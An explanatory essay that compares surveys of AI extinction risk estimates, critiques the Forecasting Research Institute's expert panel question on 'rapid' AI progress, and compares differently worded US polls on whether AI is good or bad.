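The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. It brought together superforecasters and subject specialists. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI specialist put it at 3 percent. The AI authors of 2023 gave a median of 5 percent for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. (AI Impacts has since released its 2024 round, as AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, but the 5 percent belongs to 2023.)

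In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leading figures in AI safety and related fields, surveyed attendees before the event. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median estimate of 25 percent and a mean of 34 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a poll taken a month later of the audience at a Harvard book talk. The speaker was Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the book was his own *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median estimate beforehand was in the 40 to 60 percent range.

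| Group | Date | What the question covered | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI, by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists in the same tournament | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI, by 2100 | 3% |
| Authors at six AI venues | 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI advances, no deadline | 5% |
| Safety summit attendees | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause, before 2100 | 25% |
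| Harvard audience, before the talk | March 2026 | As for the authors, assuming AI companies go largely unimpeded | 40–60% |

The highest figure is more than a hundred times the lowest, but only the two tournament figures come from the same question asked at the same time. Those two differ by a factor of eight, and differences in wording or date can't be the cause.

The other rows differ in several ways at once. The tournament figures cover extinction alone, while the other three also include disempowerment, which many people consider much likelier. One summit attendee put extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. The summit question did not mention AI, so a respondent could include nuclear war or a pandemic. Kestin and Soares took their wording from the AI authors' survey but told people to assume that companies would proceed largely without outside interference,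 which rules out successful regulation. They also replaced the blank for a number with seven ranges, the lowest being "under 5 percent" and the middle one "roughly a coin flip", so half of the AI authors' answers would have fallen at or near the bottom of the scale. AI also advanced a great deal between 2022 and 2026.

Even so, differences between the groups probably account for much of the spread. The AI authors' median ranged only from 5 to 10 percent across different wordings. People who think extinction is very unlikely have little reason to attend a summit on preventing it or a talk arguing that it is coming. Only eight of the 89 people in the Harvard sample were faculty or academic researchers, and about half worked outside academia.

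Kestin and Soares also asked, in the same words other pollsters had used, whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Before the talk, 93 percent of their audience agreed, compared with 70 percent of US voters in 2023 and about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024. Some of the difference may be due to the dates, but a survey labelled "Harvard" could evidently have reported either 40 or 93 percent.

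### One questionnaire sent to four groups

An older survey shows more clearly how the choice of respondents affects the answers. In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent the same short questionnaire to four groups (Müller and Bostrom 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*). They asked when there would be a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence, defined as machines able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. This is a less demanding definition than the one AI Impacts later used. They also asked respondents to assign probabilities, totalling 100 percent, to five possible long-run effects on humanity.

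| Group | Replied | Response rate | Even odds by (median) | "Extremely bad" (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 65% | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 10% | 2050 | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2050 | 8% |

The groups' estimates of the date differed by only ten years, but their estimates of the chance of catastrophe differed by a factor of four. The published summary combined all the groups and put the chance of a "bad" or "extremely bad" outcome at about one in three, while the figure among the most-cited authors was 21 percent.

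The combined figure leans towards the more worried groups because they replied more often. Müller organised the philosophy conference, and he and Bostrom organised or hosted the general intelligence ones, so people there knew who was asking. Weighting each group by the number of replies gives an average of about 17 percent for "extremely bad", close to the published 18. Weighting by the number of people invited gives about 12 percent. Neither weighting is right, because there is no reason why "AI experts" should consist of these four groups in either proportion.

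Some people also refused to take the survey. Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI who had spoken at the philosophy conference, wrote that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". To find out whether refusals like his had skewed the results, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 people who had not replied and pressed them personally, and three answered. Two of the three were from the group of most-cited authors, and they expected machines to match humans earlier than that group did overall, which goes against the worry that sceptics had stayed away. But three answers are too few to settle much, and the views of those who still refused mattered most for this check.

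### Bigger lists and smaller ones

A longer list of researchers does not necessarily give a clearer picture of expert opinion. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London compiled a list of authors from 43,325 papers posted to four AI sections of the preprint server arXiv between 2020 and early 2024. The list included scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. The team emailed 99,516 authors in the summer of 2024 and offered no payment.

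O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 percent, counting all 7,595 people who started the survey. The 5,318 who finished make up 5.3 percent of those invited, and the 4,260 whose answers the team analysed make up 4.3 percent. The team thinks this is the largest survey of AI researchers ever conducted, and it probably was in mid-2024, but it is also the one with the lowest response rate.

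The result that drew most attention is that only 3 percent of researchers named existential risk when asked what one thing most worried them about AI. More named malicious use (11 percent), misuse (10 percent) and misinformation (9 percent). O'Donovan and colleagues treat this as a corrective to the attention extinction gets in the media and policy. It shows that extinction is not the main worry for most of these researchers, but it doesn't conflict with the AI authors' 5 percent estimate, because a person can see a 5 percent chance of catastrophe and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here.

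The 3 percent figure for existential risk also depends on how the team sorted the written answers into 51 categories. The team counted worries about alignment and control (4.0 percent), disempowerment (1.0 percent), advanced AI (2.0 percent) and unspecified safety fears (1.6 percent) separately. Adding these to existential risk gives at most 12 percent, since one answer could fall into up to three categories. That is still a minority, but it would have put the subject near the top of the list instead of in the middle.

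This sample was built very differently from Pew's, but both show experts to be more optimistic than the public about the balance of AI's benefits and harms. Nine percent of the researchers thought AI's risks outweigh its benefits, compared with 28 percent of the British public in an official survey.

O'Donovan and colleagues also summarise a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). There is no agreed definition of AGI, but it usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The question covered only one route to AGI, so the result does not show that three quarters of AI researchers doubt AGI is coming. In the arXiv authors' survey, 51 percent agreed that AGI was inevitable and 24 percent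 disagreed. The two results are consistent if many researchers expect AGI to require a new method.

The smallest of these surveys, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), covers what experts know. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and got 111 responses. Most of the safety researchers who replied came from a fellowship programme he took part in. He asked respondents how well they knew certain terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on.

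Field's abstract says that only 21 percent of respondents "had heard of" the term, but in the results that figure is the share who said they knew it well or knew a fair amount about it. Another 63 percent had either never heard of it or had only heard of it, so the share who had at least heard of it must be higher than 21 percent. Even so, most respondents knew little or nothing about one of the main arguments for taking catastrophic risk seriously.

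People who knew these terms were also more worried. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 percent agreed that we can always just turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41 percent of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, but worry could just as well lead people to read the literature, and the roughly ten safety researchers in his sample were both worried and well read. The correlation between knowing "instrumental convergence" and thinking catastrophic risks are overstated was weak (−0.23). Field also gave respondents short readings, some of which argued that AI is dangerous, and their views hardly changed. In the AI authors' survey, people who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median answer as the rest.

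### What each kind of expert is good for

Publishing researchers are the easiest group to define in a way others can check. A team can list everyone who published at a venue without knowing their views on risk, and can repeat the exercise later. These researchers understand how the systems work, but Grace and colleagues point out that they are experts in AI research, not in forecasting it. They are also mostly academics. About three quarters of the arXiv authors who replied worked at universities or research organisations, while companies now build the leading systems. Surveying publishing researchers is the right way to find out what the research community believes.

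Practitioners, meaning people who build or sell AI products or use them at work, know things that authors may not, such as how often a promising tool fails in a real office. Their answers are more informative about adoption and jobs than about extinction. They also have more at stake. In the arXiv survey, researchers at companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Pew tried to include practitioners by adding trade events, but so few people at companies replied that its headline figure mostly describes academics.

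Forecasters have a record of scored predictions, which makes them the best choice for questions with a date and a clear answer, although the superforecasters in Steinhardt's contest still underestimated AI progress. Their record is much weaker evidence of how well they can predict human extinction, because good forecasters often start from how frequently something has happened before, and human extinction never has. Their estimate of 0.38 percent deserves some weight as the view of careful people with no particular tie to the field, but nobody has tested their skill on a question like this.

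Specialists in AI risk have spent the most time on the question, and if Field is right, many other experts don't know the arguments well enough to reject them. But people usually become specialists because they already find the risk serious, so we can't tell how much of a summit median of 25 percent comes from studying the problem and how much from who chose to study it. A better test would be to recruit people with no prior view, pay them to study the arguments on both sides for some weeks, and then ask for their views.

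The Harvard event, which had one speaker and lasted about an hour, was a very rough version of this. Of 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject beforehand, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to weigh the counterarguments raised in the conversation, but with only ten of them, the result could easily be chance.

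Until someone runs a proper test, it is better to examine the specialists' arguments than to treat their median answer as a measurement. Averaging all the groups would not solve the problem, because the average would depend on how many people from each group the survey happened to include.

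## An expert panel's vote forecast that was reported as a probability

In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average AI expert saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But the institute had asked the experts what share of their own panel would, at the end of 2030, pick "rapid" as the best description of progress so far, not how likely rapid progress was. An expert can give quite different answers to those two questions while holding the same beliefs about AI.

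### Who is on the panel

Members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel answer five or six forecasting questions about once a month. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the institute's first report on the project, 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys. Of these, 119 worked on AI policy, 76 were computer scientists, 76 worked in the AI industry and 68 were economists. The institute also surveyed 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

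AI Impacts and Pew listed everyone who had appeared at certain conferences or published in certain places. The institute instead looked for prominent people whom a policymaker might consult, such as highly cited computer scientists and economists, staff at leading AI companies, and researchers at think tanks. The full list had about 4,000 people, and 280 of them (7 percent) took part. Panelists could also recommend colleagues, which probably accounts for most of the other 59 participants.

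The institute also checked whether people with a particular outlook were more likely to join. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14 percent of those invited and 28 percent of those who answered the first survey, so they were more than twice as likely to take part as everyone else:

(0.28 / 0.14) / (0.72 / 0.86) = 2.4

In the debate over the survey of AI authors, a defender expected opinion to change response rates by a factor of about 1.5. The gap here is larger, but the two cases differ. The institute counted anyone who works on AI safety as having ties, some of these people may have come through referrals, and a monthly commitment probably deters uninterested people more than a single 16-minute survey does. The results hardly changed when the institute weighted the group down to its share of the invitations.

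The public sample is less typical of the public. It consists mostly of people who had worked hard on the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier online studies, weighted to match the US population. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026, 42 percent of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of US adults in Pew's 2024 survey. The experts in the two surveys were much closer, at 57.5 and 56 percent. The surveys' dates differ, and their answer options may too, but weighting by age, education and party cannot correct for differences between people who enjoy long forecasting surveys and people who don't.

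### Why the institute asked about a vote

Experts receive up to $2,000 a year for taking part and can win prizes for accuracy. For yes-or-no events the institute uses the Brier score, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better:

score = (forecast − outcome)²

A forecaster who believes an event is 23 percent likely can expect a score of 0.177 by reporting 23 percent, and 0.25 by reporting 50 percent. The honest answer has the lowest, and therefore best, expected score. For a quantity, such as a share of people, the institute squares the distance between the guess and the result. The best guess is the average of the results the forecaster thinks possible, weighted by how likely each one is.

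A forecast can be scored only by comparing it with a result. Company reports can show how many ride-hailing trips driverless cars provide, but no official record shows whether AI progress was "rapid". The institute therefore wrote descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress and plans to have the panel vote on them in December 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI can write a prize-worthy novel, compress years of research into days or weeks, and outperform any freelance software engineer. The experts had to predict what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario.

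### Three questions with three different answers

The researchers described this question in three ways. The full wording, in an appendix, asked for a percentage of panelists. A footnote described it as the probability that panelists would choose each scenario. The main text gave the result as the chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario. Yarrow Bouchard pointed out the mismatch in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025). The pseudonymous Effective Altruism Forum writer titotal then worked through the consequences in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*.

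The table shows how an expert who thinks rapid progress is 23 percent likely would best answer each version of the question, under titotal's assumptions about how the panel would vote.

| What the question asks for | Best answer |
|---|---|
| The chance that progress will be rapid | 23% |
| The chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice | 36% |
| The share of panelists who will choose "rapid" | 37% |

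To predict the panel's most common choice, the expert has to allow for the panel being wrong. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the panel picks "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and a 20 percent chance that it does so if progress is not:

0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20 = 20.7 + 15.4 = 36 percent

This panel leans slightly towards "rapid", but the answer would be too high even without the lean. If the panel were wrong 10 percent of the time in either direction, the result would be 28 percent. The expert thinks rapid progress is unlikely, so there are more possible futures in which the panel could wrongly say "rapid" than in which it could miss rapid progress.

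To predict the share, the expert has to guess how many people would choose "rapid" in each case. In titotal's example there are 57 panelists, of whom 49 choose it if progress is rapid and 13 if it isn't:

0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13 = 21 people, or 37 percent

The post gives 20 people, or 35 percent, which does not quite follow from its own numbers. The best guess also depends on the scoring rule. If the institute had scored the distance between guess and result without squaring it, the best guess would have been 13 people, the more likely of the two results.

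The 36 and 37 percent figures are close only because of the numbers used in the example. An expert who is sure that the vote will split 30 percent "rapid", 50 percent "moderate" and 20 percent "slow" should forecast a 30 percent share for "rapid" and a zero percent chance that it comes first. Bouchard compares this to an election forecast, in which a candidate's predicted 55 percent of the vote is not a 55 percent chance of winning.

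All three answers are the same if the expert expects every panelist to judge correctly. The share choosing "rapid" would then be either 100 percent or zero, and the best guess would be 0.23 × 100 = 23 percent. The original summary was therefore accurate only for a panel whose members are always right. That is hard to believe, because the panelists' written comments show that they already disagree about the past. One saw nothing in the two and a half years since ChatGPT to justify expecting rapid progress, while another called the last three years of progress "qualitatively immense".

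### What the experts may have believed

The calculation also works backwards. If the experts did predict the vote, as the question asked, the belief behind an answer of 23 percent is:

chance of rapid progress = (23 − share if not rapid) / (share if rapid − share if not rapid)

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing "rapid" if it is not | Implied chance of rapid progress |
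|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

The same answer could come from someone who thinks rapid progress is very unlikely or from someone who gives it a one-in-three chance. The institute's 95 percent confidence interval for the figure was only 22.1 to 23.7 percent because it accounted for how many people answered, but not for how they interpreted the question.

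Many of them probably never did this arithmetic. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly describing the scenarios, and didn't end with a reminder of what to estimate. One superforecaster on the panel said afterwards that he had misread it. If most people gave their own probability of rapid progress, the original summary was more accurate than the corrected one. If some did and others predicted the vote, the 23 percent is an average of answers to different questions, and rewording the summary can't fix that.

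### The correction and the institute's defence

By early December 2025 the institute had changed its forum announcement and the three passages in its report that cited the figure. The report now states that the average expert thinks 23 percent of panelists will say that AI most closely matches the rapid scenario.

Ezra Karger, a co-author of the report, defended the question's design by arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so the institute needs a vote to measure who forecast well. He also argued that predicting other people's votes separates a forecaster's own views from the panel's. For example, a panelist who will call progress "rapid" whatever happens can still make a useful prediction about how everyone else will vote.

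titotal agreed that some questions should be scoreable but wanted the direct question as well. A single number can't separate an expert who thinks rapid progress is 50 percent likely and trusts the panel from one who thinks the panel will vote at random. titotal suggests asking for the chance of each scenario first, and then for a prediction of the vote that the institute can score. This seems right, and it would have cost the institute little. The same survey asked for the probability that AI would reach various levels of social impact by 2040, and the institute said in advance that it would never score the answers.

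Karger also argued that the error did not greatly affect the report's five main findings, because each had several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted that one flawed question out of 18 does not discredit the report. For instance, the finding that experts expect slower progress than the heads of AI companies also rests on a median forecast of 2 percent growth in white-collar jobs by 2030. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, by contrast, had warned of unemployment reaching 10 to 20 percent. But few people repeat a whole set of findings, and the 23 percent figure was the closest thing in the report to an answer on whether AI will soon transform the world.

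### Was the "slow" scenario already fast?

The correction does not address Bouchard's original complaint, which was about the scenarios. Even in the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, though slowly and with occasional help. None of the scenarios described AI barely improving. Bouchard argues that this could anchor the answers, because calling so much progress "slow" suggests that anything less is hardly worth considering. For comparison, forecasters on the site Metaculus did not expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032.

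One of the report's authors replied that panelists were choosing the best match, so anyone who expected stagnation could choose "slow". Adding more scenarios would also have made a long survey longer. Some respondents had the opposite objection, that the slow scenario had already happened.

The reply explains how a pessimist about progress could answer, but the report described those answers misleadingly. Its summary gave a 28 percent chance that progress would "plateau at close-to-current levels", although the "slow" scenario included new abilities for software, songwriting and robots. Experts who expected no improvement and experts who expected dishwashing robots would both have chosen "slow", so the 28 percent cannot show how many expected a plateau.

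The slow scenario no longer looks ambitious for software, though it is harder to judge for robots. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a system can complete by how long they would take a human expert. In May 2026, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks of about three hours, and it could probably finish a fair share of much longer ones.

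Even if the scenarios turn out to be realistic, they may have anchored respondents' answers. To test this, the institute would have to show a random half of the panel a different set, perhaps with a fourth scenario in which AI stagnates. It used only one set, though the author who replied to Bouchard said that the project is running tests of question framing. One result suggests that the format influenced answers. The public expected less progress than experts on 71 percent of the comparable forecasts, yet gave "rapid" a larger share, 26 percent against the experts' 23. People who are unsure how to divide 100 points among three options may start by giving each a third, which would pull their answer for "rapid" upwards.

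### Five percent or 1 in 15 million

Bouchard also pointed to an earlier test in which the institute asked college graduates, in two formats, how likely humans were to go extinct by 2100. When it asked for a percentage, the median answer was 5 percent. When it asked for odds of "1 in X" and gave examples of unlikely events, such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

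The test combined the "1 in X" format with examples, so it can't show how much of the gap came from each. The examples could have anchored people to tiny numbers. A percentage question has the opposite problem, since someone who thinks of 1 percent as the smallest normal answer has no easy way to express one in a million.

This matters for the AI authors' median of 5 percent. Katja Grace replies that researchers have seen the effect only once and that it may not apply to people who work on AI. AI researchers use probabilities in their work, so they are probably less likely than other graduates to write 5 percent when they mean one in a million. This is a reason to expect a smaller effect, but it doesn't show that there is none. Grace could test this by giving a random part of her next sample the "1 in X" version, with and without the examples.

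The effect should be much weaker for the panel's 23 percent, because someone who thinks an outcome has about a one-in-four chance can easily say so in either format.

### How the panel's forecasts have fared

Some of the panel's forecasts can already be compared with events. In the fourth round, in late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how well the best AI model would do on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected a score of 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

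The institute cautions that the set of problems changes over time, so later models could score lower on new sets, although the question's final result cannot now fall below 33 percent. A reader commented on the post that the hard set had only 15 problems. The forecast of 14 percent therefore meant solving about two, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Three extra problems would be weak evidence on their own, but forecasters also underestimated progress in earlier tests, including the institute's 2022 tournament, where both experts and superforecasters did so.

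Two other forecasts also look too cautious. The median expert gave a 20 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2030. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, in November 2026, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof. In the eighth round, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert expected the best AI system at the end of 2026 to succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of up to 3.4 hours. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and METR published the Mythos result of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

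The eighth round was also the first to repeat an earlier question, which asked about AI's social impact by 2040. Respondents divided their probability among levels on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade", like credit cards, and 8 is a "technology of the century", like electricity. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that following the same people may help separate real changes of mind from noise, which is hard to do with the AI authors' survey because it draws mostly new people each time.

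For AGI, the institute asked more carefully than it had about rapid progress. Experts gave the probability that a majority of panelists would agree, at some point before 2100, that AGI exists, and then the year in which they expected this to happen if it did. The median probability was 80 percent and the median year was 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute summarised this as a median forecast that AGI "will occur by 2050", which drops both the panel's vote and the "if". Multiplying the two medians gives a rough idea of the difference:

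chance of a majority by 2050 = 0.80 × 0.50 = 40 percent

The same method gives 60 percent by 2065, so even odds probably come in the late 2050s.

Good Judgment, the company that supplied the panel's superforecasters, made a similar complaint about another round in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). It argues that the institute's blog post about when AI will beat superforecasters left out nuance that was in the full report. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasters, but anyone can check its claim by comparing the two documents.

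The ninth round, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), still used the three scenarios. Experts estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 percent of humanity by 2100. The median was 2 percent if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. To combine such figures into one overall estimate, a policymaker needs the probability of each scenario, which the vote question did not measure. If rapid progress has a 23 percent chance, the rapid scenario adds about 2.3 percentage points to the overall risk. If the chance is 4 or 33 percent, which the same answers could imply, it adds 0.4 or 3.3 points.

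## Five ways of asking Americans whether AI is good or bad

The summary misrepresented the expert panel's 23 percent by describing a different question from the one the experts had answered. Polls of the public have a simpler problem, which is that several pollsters ask whether Americans think well or badly of AI, but each words the question differently. In 2026, 9 percent gave a positive answer in two surveys and 42 percent did in another.

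Max Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026), published by the data website Our World in Data, compares five surveys that asked Americans whether AI is good or bad. Roser left out opt-in polls. Four of the five surveys used panels recruited at random, and the fifth phoned random numbers. All five pollsters weight their samples to match US adults and publish their questions, so most of the differences between their results should come from the wording and the date.

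### The five questions

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) reports on a June survey of 3,488 adults. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) covers a May survey of 3,270 adults, run with Bentley University. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on 1,320 adults surveyed in June and July, and Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 1,397 adults reached by phone in March. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) gives the AI results from an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll (2026) of 2,545 adults in October.

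| Pollster | Question | Answers offered | Negative | Middle | Positive | Negative answers per positive answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | How people feel about the "increased use" of AI in daily life | Mainly excited; mainly concerned; both equally | 52% | 37% | 9% | 5.8 |
| Gallup | Whether AI does more harm or more good | More harm than good; equal amounts; more good than harm | 39% | 52% | 9% | 4.3 |
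| Annenberg Public Policy Center | What "the impact of artificial intelligence (AI) on the U.S. will be" over 10 years | Very or somewhat positive; equal; somewhat or very negative | 39% | 35% | 18% | 2.2 |
| Quinnipiac University | What AI will do in "your day-to-day life" | More good than harm; more harm than good | 55% | none offered | 34% | 1.6 |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | Whether AI is good or bad for society | Degrees of good and bad, up to "extremely" | 57% | none offered | 42% | 1.4 |

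The remaining respondents were unsure or gave no answer. They made up 11 percent in the Quinnipiac poll, 8 percent in the Annenberg survey and about 1 percent in the Pew and ABC polls.

Roser is right that the overall direction is consistent, as negative answers outnumber positive ones in all five surveys. The smallest gap is 15 points, in the ABC poll, where the margin of sampling error is 2 points on each share and roughly 4 on the gap. Sampling error can't explain a gap that large, let alone negative gaps in all five.

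The percentages are much less consistent. Quinnipiac's 55 percent supports the claim that most Americans think AI does more harm than good, but Gallup's 39 percent does not. All five support the weaker claim that more Americans see AI negatively than positively.

### What a middle option does

When pollsters offer a middle answer, many people take it, and some of them have mixed feelings. Quinnipiac asked separately how concerned and how excited people were, and 80 percent were very or somewhat concerned while 35 percent were very or somewhat excited. Those shares add up to 115 percent, so at least 15 percent of adults were both. A question that makes people choose one side hides this group, and a question with a middle option may mix them with people who have no opinion and want to move on.

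The last column of the table is a simple way to compare surveys with different answer options:

ratio = share of negative answers / share of positive answers

The ratio of negative to positive answers leaves out people who choose a middle option, but the option can still change the ratio if it draws a larger proportion from one side than the other. If it drew a third of each side in the ABC poll, 38 percent would be negative and 28 percent positive, and the ratio would still be 1.4 to 1. Gallup's figures are 39 and 9 percent. Compared with the ABC poll, its negative share is about a third smaller and its positive share almost four fifths smaller.

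The likely reason is that people who dislike AI tend to feel more strongly about it than people who like it. In the ABC News poll, 17 percent called AI extremely bad for society and 2 percent called it extremely good. People with mild opinions are the most likely to choose a middle answer when one is offered, and most people who think well of AI hold that opinion mildly. The two polls also differed in date and wording, so this comparison is only suggestive. A proper test would offer the middle answer to a random half of one sample.

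The ratio therefore shows which side is ahead but is a poor measure of by how much. It is also unstable when one side is small. Pew's ratio rose from 5.0 in 2025 to 5.8 in 2026 because the concerned share rose by two points and the excited share fell by one. Reporting both shares, along with the share in the middle, avoids this problem.

Pollsters themselves sometimes leave out the middle answer. A chart in Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) omits people who were equally concerned and excited, with a note to that effect. The headline finding is that 55 percent of adults under 30 are more concerned than excited. Roughly a third feel both equally, a figure that appears in the text but not in the chart.

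Even within one survey, the same people can give very different ratios of negative to positive answers. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel W173* (2025) found that in June 2025, 50 percent were more concerned than excited about AI and 10 percent were more excited than concerned, a ratio of 5. When asked to rate AI's risks and benefits for society separately, 57 percent rated the risks high or very high and 25 percent rated the benefits that way, a ratio of 2.3.

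### AI for society, AI for me

Responses depend on the subject of the question as well as the answer options. When Ipsos asked in 2025 whether "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks", 42 percent of Americans saw more benefits and 41 percent saw more drawbacks. When Pew asked about AI in daily life that year, five people were concerned for every one who was excited.

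Second Raven, in *What Do People Really Think About AI*, tried to find out why. It put the Ipsos statement to 500 US adults on 30 October 2025, then had an AI interviewer ask what they had been picturing. Most had thought of tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini, and others of virtual assistants, fitness trackers or something futuristic. About 36 percent had considered effects on society, such as lost jobs, and the rest only effects on individuals.

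| What respondents had in mind | More benefits | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Only effects on individuals | 62% | 10% |
| At least some effects on society | 31% | 39% |

Second Raven concludes that what people had in mind entirely determined their answers, but the study can't show that. Nobody assigned respondents to think about society, and people who already disliked AI may have been more likely to bring up lost jobs when asked why. Some of the explanations may also be justifications made up after the fact, since the interview followed the answer. The replication did not reproduce the Ipsos result, since 50 percent agreed and only 20 percent disagreed. Its respondents evidently differed from the Ipsos sample in some way, or had different answer options. Second Raven also argues for AI-assisted interviews, so it has an interest in finding that ordinary polls miss something.

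Polls that asked the same people about both subjects better support its main idea. In the ABC News poll, 57 percent called AI bad for society, but only 49 percent called it bad for them personally, and 50 percent called it good for them. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) has similar questions from February 2026 about AI's impact over the next 20 years. For society, 40 percent expected a negative impact and 16 percent a positive one. For themselves, 31 percent expected a negative impact and 23 percent a positive one. *How do voters feel about AI* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which 50 percent of voters thought AI was good in day-to-day life and 37 percent thought it was good for society.

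Quinnipiac's result fits this pattern less well. Quinnipiac asked about people's own day-to-day lives and still found 55 percent expecting more harm than good. The word "harm" may bring worse things to mind than "bad", and an earlier question about how concerned people were about AI may have affected their answers. The available data can't separate these explanations.

Naming a familiar product in the question may also make answers about AI more favorable. Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2025) asked in December whether "artificial intelligence (AI) programs like ChatGPT" were good or bad for America. Forty-one percent said good and 40 percent said bad, even though respondents could choose "neither good nor bad". The poll covered registered voters instead of all adults, so the ChatGPT example may not be the only cause of this result.

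Results like these make Roser's title, "No matter how you ask", a little too strong. One of his own five polls found an even split when it asked about respondents personally. His conclusion holds for broad judgments of AI, which are the results most often quoted, but not for every use of AI. In the Annenberg survey's spring round, 57 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research and 16 percent a negative one. In the summer round, 6 percent expected a positive effect on personal privacy and 69 percent a negative one.

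### An older experiment with four labels

None of the comparisons above assigned the label at random, but an older American study did. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 people for the Center for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University. Each person saw one of four undefined terms, chosen at random: "artificial intelligence (AI)", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics". They were then shown ten products, all of which used AI or machine learning, and ticked the ones they thought used the technology named.

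The chapter *General attitudes toward AI* reports that, in the group that saw "AI", 63 percent ticked virtual assistants such as Siri and 56 percent ticked driverless cars. Most did not tick Google Search, Google Translate, Facebook photo tagging or film recommendations from Netflix. People may stop calling a technology AI once it becomes ordinary, or respondents may have answered carelessly, since even in the "robotics" group only 68 percent ticked industrial robots.

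The label changed the answers for every product except social robots, nine of the ten, according to the statistical tests in *Appendix C*. The tests used a stricter threshold than usual because running ten tests makes a false positive more likely. People who saw "automation" ticked about one more product on average than people who saw "AI", after adjusting for how long they spent on the survey.

Zhang and Dafoe also tested whether the label changes opinions. Random groups read that AI, robots, or AI and robots "require careful management". About 82 percent agreed, and the differences between the groups were too small to tell from chance. But most people would agree that a powerful technology needs careful management, which leaves little room for a label to matter. Zhang and Dafoe showed that labels change what people picture, but did not test whether they change the answer to "good or bad?".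 A pollster could test this by asking three random groups the same question about "AI", "AI in daily life" and "products and services using AI".

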